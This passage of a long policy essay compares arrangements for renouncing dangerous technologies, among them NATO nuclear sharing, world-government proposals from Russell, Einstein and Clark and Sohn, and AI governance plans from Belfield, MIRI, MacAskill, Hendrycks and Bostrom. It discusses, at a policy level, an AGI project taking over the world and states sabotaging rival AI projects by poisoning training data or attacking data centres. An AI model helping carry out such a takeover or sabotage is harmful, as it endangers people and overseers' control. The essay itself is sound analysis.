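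This arrangement supports renunciation by the weaker members, which cannot act alone because their crews depend on American codes and bombs. The United States remains free to act alone. Critics object that an ally flying a nuclear bomb in wartime would break the Non-Proliferation Treaty's ban on transferring control of such weapons. NATO replies that nuclear sharing began before the treaty and that the negotiators took it into account.

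### The fleet that would have shared the missiles

The United States once offered its allies something closer to joint ownership. The Multilateral Force, first proposed in 1960, would have been a NATO fleet armed with American nuclear missiles. In the best-known version, 25 surface ships would each have carried eight Polaris missiles. The participating countries would have owned and paid for the fleet together. Each ship would have had a crew from at least three countries, so that no government could take a ship for itself. In 1964 and 1965, sailors from seven countries tested mixed crewing on an American destroyer.

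The hardest question was who could order the fleet to fire. The United States insisted on a veto, and the plans generally required all the main participants to agree. Europeans would then have paid for missiles that the United States could refuse to launch. American officials hinted that they might give up their veto if Europe united, but without the veto, the fleet could have drawn the United States into a nuclear war. According to Krieger, the Kennedy administration already feared that nuclear-armed allies could do this, as a crisis in the Balkans had drawn the great powers into war in 1914.

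More vetoes would have made an unwise launch less likely but would also have made the threat to launch less believable. A body meant only to stop its members from building a weapon could accept that tradeoff more easily than an alliance that relies on the weapon to deter attack.

West Germany was the fleet's most enthusiastic supporter, which made the idea unpopular elsewhere. France would not take part. Krieger argues that Britain worked against any European nuclear force because such a force would have put British weapons on an equal footing with French ones and shifted the balance in Western Europe towards Paris. The Soviet Union objected to any German share in nuclear weapons, which made the fleet an obstacle to a non-proliferation treaty. President Johnson stopped pressing for the fleet at the end of 1964, and the Nuclear Planning Group became the substitute.

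The allies ended up being consulted about the weapons instead of owning a share of them. This kept control in fewer hands, but Krieger observes that it left West Germany totally dependent on American protection and gave it a permanently lower status than Britain and France. An alliance that trades protection for restraint in this way needs members who will accept inequality for decades.

### Europe looks for a second protector

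In March 2026 President Emmanuel Macron offered France's neighbours a version of this bargain, called "forward deterrence". According to OSW's *Sovereign, yet forward-oriented towards Europe* (2026), allies would take part in French nuclear exercises and temporarily host aircraft from France's nuclear forces. Newsday reported that Macron ruled out sharing the decision to use the weapons. According to Chatham House's *Macron's nuclear weapons offer to Europe* (2026), one purpose of the offer is to prevent proliferation, since a country under French protection has less reason to build its own bomb.

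But Macron also announced the first increase in the number of French warheads since 1992, according to CSIS's *Macron's Île-Longue Speech*. If the plan works, fewer countries will acquire nuclear weapons, but France's own arsenal will grow.

France and Germany set up a nuclear steering group the same month, apparently with tacit American support (Höller, 2026, *France, Germany create panel to advance shared nuclear deterrence plans*). In July a nuclear-capable French aircraft visited a German base for the first time, and Germany confirmed that its conventional forces would join a French nuclear exercise. By late October, France was working with ten countries, including Britain, on nuclear deterrence, according to The Jerusalem Post's *France works with European nations to increase strength as nuclear deterrent*. On December 2, France and the Netherlands announced closer cooperation on nuclear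 deterrence (Sputnik, 2026, *France, Netherlands Announce Stronger Cooperation on Nuclear Deterrence*).

NATO sees an advantage in Washington, London and Paris deciding separately on nuclear use, because an attacker cannot be sure of deterring all three. A second protector is also useful to an ally that doubts the first will defend it. Neither benefit makes nuclear use less likely once a war has begun, because each of the three leaders can order it alone.

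The French guarantee may not be a full replacement, either. The Center for Security Studies' *Europe’s Changing Nuclear Landscape* (2026) concludes that the guarantee's success depends on NATO's existing nuclear arrangements continuing, and that it needs foundations strong enough to survive political change. France elects a new president in spring 2027, and Marine Le Pen's far-right party leads the polls. The Jerusalem Post, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that France kept sole control partly so that parties across the political spectrum, including Le Pen's, could accept the plan.

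### An allied partnership for advanced AI

Belfield proposes a similar arrangement for AI. The United States would build the most advanced systems with allies in Europe, East Asia and the Commonwealth, and with companies such as Nvidia, TSMC, OpenAI and Anthropic. His main model is the F-35 fighter programme, in which allies shared the cost and the United States led the work. The data centres would be in the United States, protected by its security services.

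The partnership would begin with a pilot project and grow if that succeeded. It could eventually buy most or all of the newest chips, leaving other developers unable to train systems as large. They could instead join the project or build on its models. Members would therefore largely give up separate development without signing a ban. Belfield does not propose that the partnership itself give up military uses, and he expects the United States to gain the most in defence.

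Belfield considers several voting systems but thinks the US government would probably make the decisions after consulting its allies. The allies' power would come from their ability to leave and take their money, chip factories and researchers with them. This would give them more leverage than countries that host American bombs have, at least until the United States has a system powerful enough that it no longer needs them.

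Belfield thinks such a partnership would frighten a rival less than a purely American project would. A rival might fear that one leader could secretly decide to attack with advanced AI, but persuading several governments and companies to join a surprise attack would be hard. This argument is plausible if an attack would require the allies' help, but less convincing under the arrangement he expects, because an American president could use a finished system at an American site without asking them. The allies might find out and object, but possibly not in time.

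Locks on AI chips could improve on this. Belfield describes chips that would start a large training run only after every party had approved it cryptographically, although he suggests them for a separate agreement on chip exports. If the allies held some of the keys, they could block a training run by the United States, whereas the locks on NATO's nuclear weapons do not let allies block their use by the United States. But locks on training would not control how existing models are used.

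Belfield compares the partnership he proposes with a company project and a national project. He ranks the partnership first for legitimacy, safety, peacefulness and resistance to misuse, second for security, and last for feasibility. He presents these rankings, which are his own judgment, as a contribution to an unsettled debate.

### A wartime coalition of rivals

MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) compares its proposed halt to superintelligence with the coalitions that rivals have formed against a common enemy. Britain and the United States fought beside the Soviet Union against Nazi Germany, and the Chinese Nationalists and Communists suspended their civil war in the 1930s to resist Japan. If the United States and China came to see superintelligence as a threat of that size, they might cooperate despite their rivalry.

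NATO exists to deter an attack, but the essay argues that deterrence would fail against superintelligence because some governments and companies want it too much for threats to stop them. The coalition's members would instead have to make it impossible for anyone to build the technology unsafely. They might accept the cost, as the United States did in the Second World War, which took more than 40% of American output at its peak.

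A coalition solves the alliance's problem of leaving out the main rival, but judging by past examples, it would probably struggle to last. The essay lists seven, and by its dates the longest, the Chinese one, lasted ten years. The MIRI team thinks the halt might need to last decades. NATO has lasted 77 years, though its members were not preparing to fight one another.

The essay concedes three possible objections, that the threat is unclear, is not external and may be impossible to defeat. The second is the most serious because no member of the wartime alliance wanted Nazi Germany to win, whereas both the United States and China want more powerful AI. Even in that alliance, the United States and Britain hid the atomic bomb project from their Soviet ally. Members of a coalition against superintelligence would also be tempted to hide projects from each other, so the coalition would need the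 inspections in the MIRI draft treaty.

### Rival blocs, dependence and the use of force

An alliance can make its opponents organize against it. West Germany joined NATO in May 1955, and within days the Soviet Union and seven other communist states signed the Warsaw Pact. Krieger sees the pact as a response to West Germany's new army more than to NATO. The pact's effect is easy to exaggerate, since the Soviet Union already dominated the region's armed forces. But the bargain that persuaded West Germany to give up some weapons gave the Soviet Union no reason to do the same.

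The same could happen with AI, since Belfield would keep China out of the partnership and continue to deny it the best chips. He recognizes that China might respond with cyberattacks, a blockade or even military strikes. To reduce this risk, he proposes that the partnership share test results with rivals and perhaps accept inspections, which amounts to adding a treaty to the alliance.

A deeper weakness is that the alliance depends on its strongest member. At the London conference in 1954, US Secretary of State John Foster Dulles explained that no president could bind later ones to keep troops in Europe, though he thought a change unlikely if the policy was fundamental enough. His expectation has held so far, and American forces are still in Europe more than 70 years later.

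Many Europeans now doubt that this will continue. The Jerusalem Post reports growing uncertainty about whether the United States would risk nuclear war for an ally. In 2026 the Nuclear Planning Group issued its first ministerial statement since 2007, and the UK Defence Journal's *NATO issues first nuclear statement in message to Moscow* quotes a senior official as saying that the American guarantee was confirmed "beyond doubt". Governments can make such statements whether or not they would act on them, so the statements are weak evidence. An ally's restraint depends on its own estimate of the risk of abandonment. In the example from Gan's game, the ally would start to build once it thought its protector was more likely to abandon it than to rescue it.

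Dependence also gives the protector leverage over its allies on other matters. Belfield notes that East Asian allies could in theory support a rival AI project, but that the United States might threaten to stop defending them against China. An ally in that position would find it hard to object if the partnership began to build weapons.

Finally, an alliance exists to use force if deterrence fails. NATO's first strategic plan, in 1949, called for bombing "by all means possible with all types of weapons", and its air forces still rehearse nuclear missions every year. NATO has also gone to war when nobody had attacked a member, as in Kosovo in 1999 and Libya in 2011. Military planners in such an organisation would look for ways to use advanced AI, with good reason if a rival were doing the same.

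NATO has cut its stock of land-based nuclear weapons in Europe by more than 90% since the height of the Cold War. The deepest cuts came around 1991, as the Soviet threat faded and the United States and the Soviet Union each withdrew thousands of short-range weapons. The alliance kept most of its members from building nuclear weapons, but it gave up large numbers of its own only when the Soviet Union did too.

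## The case for world government, and the fear of tyranny

Treaties, consortia and alliances leave governments with their own armies, and a government that can fight a war can also go back on a promise to give up a weapon. Supporters of world government conclude that a renunciation will last only if an authority above all states can enforce it. The idea is centuries old. The philosopher Bertrand Russell and the physicist Albert Einstein both supported it before the Second World War and argued for it with new urgency after Hiroshima. Some officials agreed. Oppenheimer's *Atomic Weapons and American Policy* quotes Henry Stimson, the US Secretary of War when the bombs fell on Japan, who wrote in 1947 that lasting peace required a "government of the whole". Critics reply that such a government could become a tyranny, with nobody outside it to resist.

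### Why a ban might not survive a war

*The Russell-Einstein Manifesto* (Pugwash, 1955), which Russell drafted and Einstein and nine others also signed, argues that war could not safely continue even if governments banned modern weapons. Once war broke out, both sides would start making hydrogen bombs, whatever they had promised in peacetime, because if only one side made them, that side would win.

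Even if states destroy every bomb under a treaty, engineers will still know how to build one. In peacetime, a state that cheats risks sanctions, a loss of trust and a new arms race. Once it is at war with the other party, it has already suffered most of these consequences, and it may expect the weapon to bring victory.

Einstein thought treaty promises were weak even in peacetime. In a 1947 open letter to the United Nations, reprinted in Ocean Sur's *Albert Einstein* (2024), he wrote that no nation would give "more than lip service" to treaties while it considered arms vital to its security. In 1950 he added that renouncing violence could work only if states also set up a body with the power to settle disputes about their security. He expected less from inspection, which he compared to Prohibition, the American ban on alcohol.

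Peacetime bans on weapons do not always lapse in war. Britain and Germany both had large stocks of poison gas in the Second World War, and neither used them against the other on the battlefield. But gas would probably not have won the war for either side, and each expected retaliation. The argument that bans will lapse is strongest for a weapon that one side could build secretly during a war and that would then decide it. The atomic bomb looked like such a weapon in 1945, and superintelligence might be another. The manifesto still supported a ban on hydrogen bombs as a first step, because a ban would reduce the fear of a surprise attack.

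In Gan's game, an authority above states could solve the problem by punishing any state that builds. If A's rival holds back, A gets 3.2 by building and 2.5 by holding back, so a penalty of more than 0.7 would make building the worse choice if A were sure to face it. The same penalty would be enough if the rival builds, because building is then worth only 0.4 more than holding back. Making the penalty certain for a great power is difficult, and probably requires an authority with stronger forces than any member has.

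### What Russell and Einstein wanted to build

Three days after Hiroshima, Russell was writing an article about the bomb. Russell (1945), in *The Atomic Bomb*, called for an international authority with the sole power to make atomic weapons. States would hand over their bombs, bomb factories and control of all uranium. The authority would also have enough troops to protect what it held, unlike the Atomic Development Authority proposed the next year. Russell expected it to be irresistible and to face nothing worse than "occasional brief revolts".

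Einstein set out his own plan in an article that autumn. According to Time's *Einstein on Politics*, Raymond Swing wrote it for him. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union would found a world government and give it all their military strength. The Soviet Union would write the first draft of the constitution, because it did not have the bomb and distrusted the countries that did. Smaller nations could join later or stay out.

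This government would control all military matters and have one other power, to intervene in countries where a minority oppressed the majority. Einstein gave Argentina and Spain as examples. He accepted that a minority also ruled the Soviet Union, but did not think this threatened world peace. His exception for a great power shows how hard it would be to intervene fairly.

By 1947 Einstein wanted to limit the world authority to security. In *Atomic War or Peace* (1947), he proposed that member countries keep only local police and pool all their other forces. The only democratic requirement would be that each country's voters elect its representatives by secret ballot. The authority could keep atomic bombs to deter an attack but could not use them first.

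Einstein wanted to mix the national forces and station them away from home, as Austria-Hungary had done with its regiments, to stop a country from taking back its soldiers. The precedent is only partly encouraging, because the Austro-Hungarian army held together through four years of world war but broke up along national lines in the autumn of 1918.

The authority's powers would probably not stay so narrow either. Einstein himself thought it might need some control over economic matters, because economic crises can lead to war. In a 1948 message, also reprinted by Ocean Sur, he wrote that nations would never hand over their worst weapons unless the new organisation had the right and duty to settle every conflict that used to cause wars. These have included conflicts over borders, trade, religion and the treatment of minorities, so a government that settled all of them would be involved in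 most of politics.

### Whether to start without the Soviet Union

Russell feared that his plan was utopian, since neither the United States nor the Soviet Union would agree to pool its arms. His 1945 article describes a less desirable alternative, in which the United States would use its temporary monopoly to disarm every country that refused a close military alliance with it. He thought this might take "one or two wars", and that they would be short.

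Russell and Einstein disagreed about such pressure two years later. Blitz (2000), in *Russell, Einstein and the Philosophy of Non-Absolute Pacifism*, reconstructs the dispute from Einstein's marks on a copy of one of Russell's articles. Einstein thought the Soviet Union had reasons to reject the American atomic plan of 1946, which let the United States decide when to hand over its bombs. He also worried that Russell's account of Soviet motives would encourage Americans who wanted a preventive war. Russell replied that the only hope for peace, and a slender one, lay in "frightening Russia". According to Blitz, Russell was willing to threaten war and even considered starting one.

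Einstein preferred to invite the Soviet Union to join a world government and, if it refused, to begin without it. This partial world government would need to include at least two thirds of the world's main industrial and economic areas. To show that it was not an alliance against the Soviet Union, it would keep no military secrets, let Soviet observers attend all its meetings and impose no penalty for staying out. Einstein acknowledged that he saw "great peril in such a course".

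This would still have looked very much like an alliance from Moscow. Four leading Soviet scientists, including the president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, answered Einstein in a Moscow magazine in 1947. Vavilov, Frumkin and colleagues (1948) argued in *Doctor Einstein Mistaken Notions and A Reply to the Soviet Scientists* that a world government would be a cover for rule by capitalist monopolies. They saw national sovereignty as the Soviet Union's protection against hostile capitalist powers, some of which had sent troops against it after the revolution. Einstein replied that they opposed anarchy in economic life but defended it in relations between states.

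Einstein's reply exposes an inconsistency, but it does not remove the Soviets' reason for fear. The Soviet Union would have been outnumbered in almost any world parliament, and Einstein could offer only equality before the law and a promise of good faith. Eastern European organisers were no keener on his proposal. In 1948 Polish officials issued a version of his message to a peace congress that left out his call for a supranational body to hold the weapons (Gisborne Herald, *Einstein Questions Warsaw Report*, 1948).

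The 1955 manifesto accepts "distasteful limitations of national sovereignty" but does not mention world government. Wittner (2025), in *Albert Einstein and the Problem of War*, notes that Einstein kept calling for stronger global governance until his death, so he had probably not changed his mind. The looser wording may have made it easier for people from both sides of the Cold War to sign. One signatory, the French communist Frédéric Joliot-Curie, added a note that all states must agree to the limits and benefit from them.

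### Clark and Sohn's constitution for a disarmed world

The American lawyers Grenville Clark and Louis Sohn worked out in detail the kind of world government that Russell and Einstein had only sketched. Their book *World Peace Through World Law* (1958) rewrites the UN Charter article by article to create a world authority with the power to prevent war but few other powers.

Seats in the General Assembly would depend on population, within limits. The four most populous countries at the time (China, India, the Soviet Union and the United States) would each have 30 seats, and the smallest would each have one. In 1960 this would have given China one seat for about every 22 million people and the United States one for about every 6 million. The formula would stop the largest countries from dominating without giving a tiny state as much power as India. An executive council chosen by the assembly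 would replace the Security Council, and no country would have a veto.

Under Clark and Sohn's plan, countries would disarm together over ten years, each cutting its forces by a tenth every year under inspection. Einstein had argued before the war that nations would disarm "at one blow or not at all", because each would stay as strong as possible while war remained possible. Clark and Sohn tried to meet this objection by keeping the balance between rivals roughly the same at every step. The Chemical Weapons Convention later showed that staged disarmament can work, though for weapons their owners no longer valued much.

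As national armies shrank, a world police force of between 200,000 and 600,000 volunteers would grow. Clark and Sohn worried about what the force might do with its power, so they proposed recruiting it mainly from smaller countries. It would not normally carry nuclear weapons, but a separate UN body would hold some that the assembly could release if a state used nuclear weapons or was about to. A bill of rights would protect individuals against the authority, and nations would keep all powers not expressly given to it. The constitution would also cap the authority's revenue at 2% of world output, and no member could withdraw.

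The size of the world police force is the hardest thing to get right. The United States alone had about 2.5 million people in its armed forces in 1960, so the police could overpower a large country only after it had disarmed. If that country had hidden weapons or could rearm quickly, the police might lose. A much larger force could defeat any country that rebelled, but it could also take over the world, and a written bill of rights would not stop it.

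American and Soviet negotiators briefly came close to endorsing such a plan. In September 1961 they agreed on principles for complete disarmament in stages, with a UN peace force at the end. But the United States wanted to inspect the weapons each side kept as well as those it destroyed, the Soviet Union refused, and the principles never became a treaty.

### Is a world state inevitable, or necessary?

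The political scientist Alexander Wendt argues in *Why a World State Is Inevitable* (2003) that a world state will form whether or not anybody plans it, probably within 100 to 200 years. He gives two causes. Military technology makes war so destructive that states have to organize security on a larger scale, and people and states want others to recognize them as equals. Those denied equal standing keep fighting until they get it, and Wendt thinks only a common authority can guarantee it to everyone. This authority would not need a single army or president, and states could keep their own forces if they accepted a binding common procedure for deciding when to use them.

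The desire for recognition has so far produced more states. The United Nations had 51 members in 1945 and has 193 now, mainly because colonies wanted independence. Wendt can answer that colonies had to become states before they could join a common authority as equals. But his prediction is very difficult to test, because he allows two centuries for it and treats setbacks as stages. It is also little help in renouncing a weapon that may arrive much sooner.

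In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares inventions to balls drawn from an urn. Most so far have been beneficial or mixed, but we may someday draw a black ball, a technology that destroys civilization by default. In one of his examples, anyone can make a nuclear explosion from common materials. If that were possible, a few people among billions would do it, so governments would have to watch everybody closely enough to stop them.

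Bostrom describes a different danger, in which a few governments can cause the disaster and have strong reasons to do so, for instance because whoever attacks first would win safely. This is the same as Gan's problem, but with a worse outcome. Domestic policing would not help, since the governments themselves would be the danger. States would need some form of global governance strong enough to stop any of them from causing the disaster.

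The argument depends on whether such a technology exists, which Bostrom does not claim to know. He also recognizes that the remedies could make a lasting tyranny more likely. One extreme remedy would require everyone to wear a device with cameras and microphones, and officials would respond to suspicious behaviour. Even if his premises hold, they do not show that global governance requires a world government. A well-enforced treaty could be enough against a danger that requires large, visible facilities, though probably not against one that a small group could create at home.

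### A tyranny with nobody outside it

In *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795), Immanuel Kant preferred a league of free states to a world state. He accepted that, in theory, states should give up their lawless freedom as individuals do when they form a government. But states did not want to do this, and he feared that one power would absorb the others instead. He thought that laws lose their force as a government extends over more territory, and that the result would be a "soulless despotism" that ended in anarchy.

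Kant's claim about size is less convincing now. India is a democracy with more people than the whole world had when he wrote, and modern communications let a government act quickly over great distances. But they also make surveillance easier, so Kant may have been wrong to expect a world despotism to collapse.

The economist Bryan Caplan develops that worry in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008). Totalitarian governments have usually softened when a founder died and successors lost faith in the system. This happened faster in the Soviet bloc because people could see that their foreign neighbours lived better. A world state would have no neighbours to compare it with, nowhere for dissidents to escape to, and no foreign army to fear. New technology could help it choose loyal successors or keep its leaders alive longer.

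Caplan estimates the chance that a totalitarian world government will appear within the next thousand years and last at least another thousand. He puts it at 0.1% if the number of independent countries does not fall, and 25% if it falls to one. These numbers are guesses, but they show how much his argument depends on outside rivals.

Rivals can also help create tyranny. In his 1948 message, Einstein wrote that the need to prepare for war had increased the state's power over its citizens, even in well-governed countries. In 1950 he blamed the arms race for loyalty investigations, secrecy and pressure on independent thinkers in the United States. North Korea's government still uses foreign enemies to justify its controls. Ending military rivalry would therefore remove one cause of tyranny as well as one remedy for it. Caplan's argument seems stronger once a tyrant is in power, because a ruler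 with modern surveillance can find other excuses for repression.

Wendt also replies that a world despotism would be unstable because people without equal standing would keep resisting it. This may be true over centuries, but it would not reassure people living under the despotism. His reply also depends on resistance remaining possible, but a government with automated police and soldiers might need little cooperation from its subjects.

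Einstein admitted that he feared the tyranny of a world government and thought that "any government is certain to be evil to some extent", but he feared another war more. He also expected a world government to come in any case, because if states did not agree on one, the winner of the next war would impose it and rule by force.

That comparison relies on his belief that war between great sovereign powers was inevitable. No two nuclear-armed great powers have fought a full-scale war since the Soviet Union got the bomb in 1949. This is evidence against a very high risk, but it does not rule out a serious one. At a constant risk of 1% a year, the world would have had a 46% chance of avoiding such a war for the 77 years since 1949, and it would face a 63% chance of one over the next century. Someone who believes the risk is that high could reasonably accept a large risk of tyranny to prevent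 such a war. But people can eventually rebuild after most wars, and Caplan's tyranny might last a thousand years.

World government might not end war, either. Einstein would not have allowed members to secede, and he listed civil war among the risks. Oppenheimer told him that American history up to the Civil War showed how hard it is to create a federal authority among people with profound differences. The American states shared a language and a revolution, yet their war killed more than 600,000 people. Rebels in a disarmed world would at first have only police weapons, which might give the world government time to negotiate or respond. But in 1861 the South raised a large army within months, and rebels who knew how to make a banned weapon would have a strong reason to make it.

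### Restraint without a ruler

The political scientist Daniel Deudney accepts much of Einstein's diagnosis but rejects a central ruler. In *Bounding Power* (2007) he argues that nuclear weapons have made the whole world as vulnerable as a single country once was, so states can no longer protect their people on their own. But gathering all that force under one authority, he warns, would replace the danger of war with that of despotism.

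His alternative is a system of mutual restraints that prevents both, modeled mainly on the United States between its founding and the Civil War. The states gave up much of their freedom to make war and foreign policy but kept their militias, while the federal government had only a small standing army and divided its powers among separate branches. For nuclear weapons, this means countries would bind one another through deep arms control and make their remaining weapons slower to use and harder for one leader to control.

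Deudney's proposal answers Caplan better than Clark and Sohn's does, since several centres of power would survive to resist a tyrant. It does less to answer the 1955 manifesto, because states that keep some forces and the knowledge to build more can still break their restraints in a crisis. His main example lasted more than 70 years but ended in the kind of war it was meant to prevent.

### A world government that nobody founds

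In a January 2026 note for Forethought, MacAskill and his colleague Rose Hadshar argue that the first project to build AGI might become a world government in practice, even if its founders only meant to build AI.

Their argument starts with who controls the AGI, and assumes developers know how to make it do what they intend. Somebody has to decide whose instructions it follows when its written rules are unclear or need changing. The obvious choice is the project's governing board, which would also control any later systems the AGI helped to build.

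If AI then improved itself very quickly, the project could have superintelligence while everyone else was far behind. MacAskill and Hadshar suggest that the project might automate more than 99% of the economy, build an army and disarm other countries without bloodshed. It could also stop anyone else from developing a similar system. It might choose to share its power, but nobody could force it to.

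This would require progress to be fast, to continue for a long time and to stay inside one project. If improvement slowed early, competitors would catch up. If the project needed outside suppliers, they could bargain for a share of control. MacAskill and Hadshar don't know how likely these conditions are, but they think the possibility deserves serious attention.

A private AI company is less likely to become a world government than a national or multinational project, because its own government is much stronger at the start and could take it over. Other countries might restrain a national project by threatening war or withholding parts for chip production until they received a copy of the AI. They would have less leverage over a multinational consortium that included the main chip producers and had fewer powerful opponents. Such a consortium could therefore be more likely to end up ruling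 everyone else, though it could also be safer from takeover by one member.

MacAskill and Hadshar still prefer several governments to one because they consider autocracy the greater danger. In their example, a democratic leader has a 20% chance of wanting to turn the project into an autocracy. If four such leaders must all agree, the chance falls to 0.2⁴, or 0.16%. The calculation assumes that their wishes are independent. If there were a 5% chance that the same political movement brought would-be autocrats to power in all four countries, the risk would be at least 30 times higher. The calculation also assumes that no leader can act alone, but in MacAskill's proposed consortium the United States could decide ordinary matters by itself.

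They would limit membership to democracies, partly because the United States would probably refuse a global democracy that took away most of its power. They also cite a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern. In the countries most likely to join the project, only 31% did. These answers concern national government, so they are weak evidence of how people would vote on a world body.

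Their most controversial argument is that including everyone would add fairly little moral diversity. Going from one ruler to 100 million represented people increases the number by eight orders of magnitude, while going from hundreds of millions to 8 billion adds only about one. The arithmetic is right, but it does not measure what the excluded people would lose. A coalition of rich democracies could contain many moral views and still agree to put its own citizens first.

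Each member's share of the votes would be fixed in advance. Forethought's reason is that advanced technology could let a country increase its population very quickly, perhaps by creating digital citizens. Under one person, one vote, a country with 10% of the voters could win a majority by growing just over ninefold while the others stayed the same. One country, one vote would overrepresent small countries, about 100 of which would each have at least 100 times as much voting power per person as the United States. Fixed weights avoid both problems, but MacAskill and Hadshar recognize that the weights could become very unfair as populations changed.

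They would therefore make the arrangement temporary, like MacAskill's consortium, so that members could renegotiate it after more thought and with better AI. But if one member or the project's leaders already controlled a superintelligence, the expiry date would not force them to give it up. A time limit would need practical support, such as several governments holding keys that the system needed to keep working.

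Countries outside the project would need benefits and guarantees like those in MacAskill's consortium, or they might steal the AI, take risks to build their own or attack the data centres. MacAskill and Hadshar say they hold all these conclusions weakly, and the conclusions apply only to the danger of an accidental world government. Someone more worried about governments abusing AI might prefer to leave it with companies.

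### A one-month pause for a world convention

MacAskill has separately proposed that governments agree on how to use their new power before one of them becomes too strong to restrain. The United States would promise to stop developing the most advanced AI for a month once a panel of experts judged that rapid self-improvement was about to begin. The panel would use technical tests and economic indicators as guides. During that month, delegates would meet to draft treaties on further AI development, new weapons of mass destruction, the resources of space and the rights of digital beings. They would also discuss how to protect democracy once machines could replace soldiers and police.

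Other countries could send delegates if they verifiably paused too and did not try to steal American models. The United States would probably make the final decisions. MacAskill compares this to the founding of the United Nations, whose charter he describes as almost wholly American. He wants the convention to happen late enough that leaders take the danger seriously and can use AI to help them negotiate, but early enough that other countries' threats still matter.

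A month is very short for such an agenda. Delegates took two months to finish the UN Charter in 1945, after the great powers had already negotiated much of it. MacAskill expects experts to prepare drafts in advance and thinks the convention could be extended. He also argues that a short pause is feasible because the United States could stop for a month without losing its lead. Pausing, he adds, might also let it avoid theft, attacks or a cutoff of chip supplies.

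He concedes that the plan would fail if AI improved from the threshold to superintelligence in days, or if the leading country was less than a month ahead. One reader raised the opposite problem, that governments might wait for an explosion of progress that never came and neglect dangers that built up gradually. The panel could also announce an explosion too early because a model had passed a particular test.

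The main weakness is enforcement, because after the pause the United States might become powerful enough to ignore any treaty it had signed. MacAskill suggests that the treaties could require later development to take place in an international project, but other countries would need a way to enforce that too. Even the pause would depend on checks that did not yet exist when he wrote. Neither China nor the United States could confirm within a month that the other's companies had stopped unless inspectors already knew where the chips were and had permission to examine them.

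## The case for leaving control with nations

All the institutions described so far require a state to trust outsiders with part of its security. Some strategists and policymakers think this is unnecessary, because a government can deter dangerous projects abroad, regulate them at home, and give up weapons on its own when they are no longer worth keeping. They object to shared control mainly because it is slow, and a country that waits for its partners may lose a race or a war.

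### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that rivals can already stop one another from dominating the world with AI by wrecking any project that looks likely to succeed. It calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without suffering one in return.

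The argument starts with a state that sees a rival getting close to superintelligence. The rival could lose control of the system and endanger everyone, or keep control and perhaps overpower everyone else. Either way, the first state has good reason to sabotage the project, and a rival that expects sabotage has little reason to begin.

Sabotage could start with spying, then move to secret interference, such as corrupting training data or making chips fail more often. If that failed, the state could openly attack the data centre's computers or power supply, first with cyberattacks and then with missiles. Hendrycks and colleagues think missiles would probably be unnecessary. They also think the target could do little to protect itself, because a data centre above ground cannot survive hypersonic missiles and one underground might take three to five times as long to build.

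Gan's game helps show when the threat would work. If A builds the technology, B gets a payoff of 0.6 by doing nothing and 1.0 by racing. If B destroys A's project, neither state has the technology, and B gets 2.5 minus whatever it loses through the sabotage, including any risk of war. B should therefore prefer successful sabotage to racing if that loss is less than 1.5.

A has paid to build but gains nothing from it, so its payoff is 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 = 1.9. A race would leave it with only 1.0, so sabotage deters A less than detection by inspectors does. A does better by holding back only if the chance of successful sabotage is above about 54%, compared with 32% for detection followed by a race.

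Hendrycks and colleagues prefer deterrence to a moratorium because armed forces want the capabilities that would trigger a moratorium, and each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. Deterrence doesn't require long negotiations, since states only have to recognize that they can all sabotage one another.

But they acknowledge that a state could misread an attack and respond with something worse. They want governments to state in advance what they would do at each stage. Training runs also go wrong for ordinary reasons, which they see as useful cover for a cyberattack. The same uncertainty could start a conflict if a government blamed its rival for a software bug. Sabotage that the victim never notices may delay a project, but it does not deter anyone from starting another.

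The threat could also fail because nobody carries it out, or because the sabotage does not stop the programme. Hendrycks and colleagues mention that the United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It did not attack, and China tested a bomb in 1964. They also cite the Stuxnet computer worm as an example of covert sabotage. It damaged Iranian centrifuges but did not end Iran's uranium enrichment.

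According to MIRI's *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), deterrence stays stable only while states can see and sabotage one another's AI projects. They probably can while training takes many thousands of chips, but that could change. Security at AI companies would also have to be strong enough to keep terrorists from stealing a model but weak enough to let rival governments in. MIRI rates the risk of war under this arrangement as high and the risk of losing control of AI as medium.

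Hendrycks and colleagues suggest several ways to make the standoff safer. States could build data centres far from cities, promise not to fortify them, share off-switches, and accept inspections that distinguish a bid for superintelligence from a commercial chatbot. These ideas are sensible, but they would turn deterrence into something much like a treaty. Sabotage also restrains only attempts at dominance. Hendrycks and colleagues also urge states to adopt AI-enabled weapons, so a successful standoff would leave most military AI in place.

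### Bostrom's Open Global Investment

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis can be used to argue for strong global governance, but his plan for AGI is much less ambitious. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) would leave development to one or more companies under the laws of their host country, and let people and governments around the world buy shares in them.

In his most detailed example, a single American company sells shares to foreign governments, including rivals, perhaps up to 20% for any one country. The US government promises not to nationalize the company or force foreign shareholders to sell. To make that promise harder to break, the company puts some of its data centres abroad. A group of countries could also hold keys to the data centres in America, and shutting them down would take two thirds of the group.

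Bostrom relies on property rights because they are older and better tested than any new institution for AGI. Rich and powerful people in many countries would lose money if a government seized the AGI company, so they would have a reason to defend it. A rival state with a stake in the company might also feel less need to race against it or sabotage it. He expects this only to reduce the urgency or scale of China's own projects, not to make China give them up today.

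Bostrom compares his plan with three others. A new Manhattan Project, run by the US government alone, would exclude 95.8% of the world's people. An international laboratory modelled on CERN, the European centre for particle physics, would be fairer and perhaps more acceptable to the great powers. But it would be slow to set up, need a lot of public money, and struggle to keep secrets with staff from so many countries. A consortium modelled on Intelsat would be closer to his plan, since its members would invest and share the profits, but private investors could not take part and governments would have to negotiate a treaty first. He concedes that other countries might still prefer it, because it would seem more legitimate and they would lose less of the profit to American taxes. None of the four plans would prevent competing projects without further agreements.

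He compares fairness using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, when everyone has the same, to nearly 1, when one person has everything. He estimates 0.90 to 0.92 for the world's ownership of shares, and 0.96 for a project that belongs equally to all Americans and to nobody else. Share ownership is slightly more equal by this measure, but votes could be much less equal than shares. In his illustration, ordinary shares have one vote each and special shares have 1,000. If the founders held 1% of all shares, all of them special, and everyone else held ordinary ones, the founders would have 91% of the votes.

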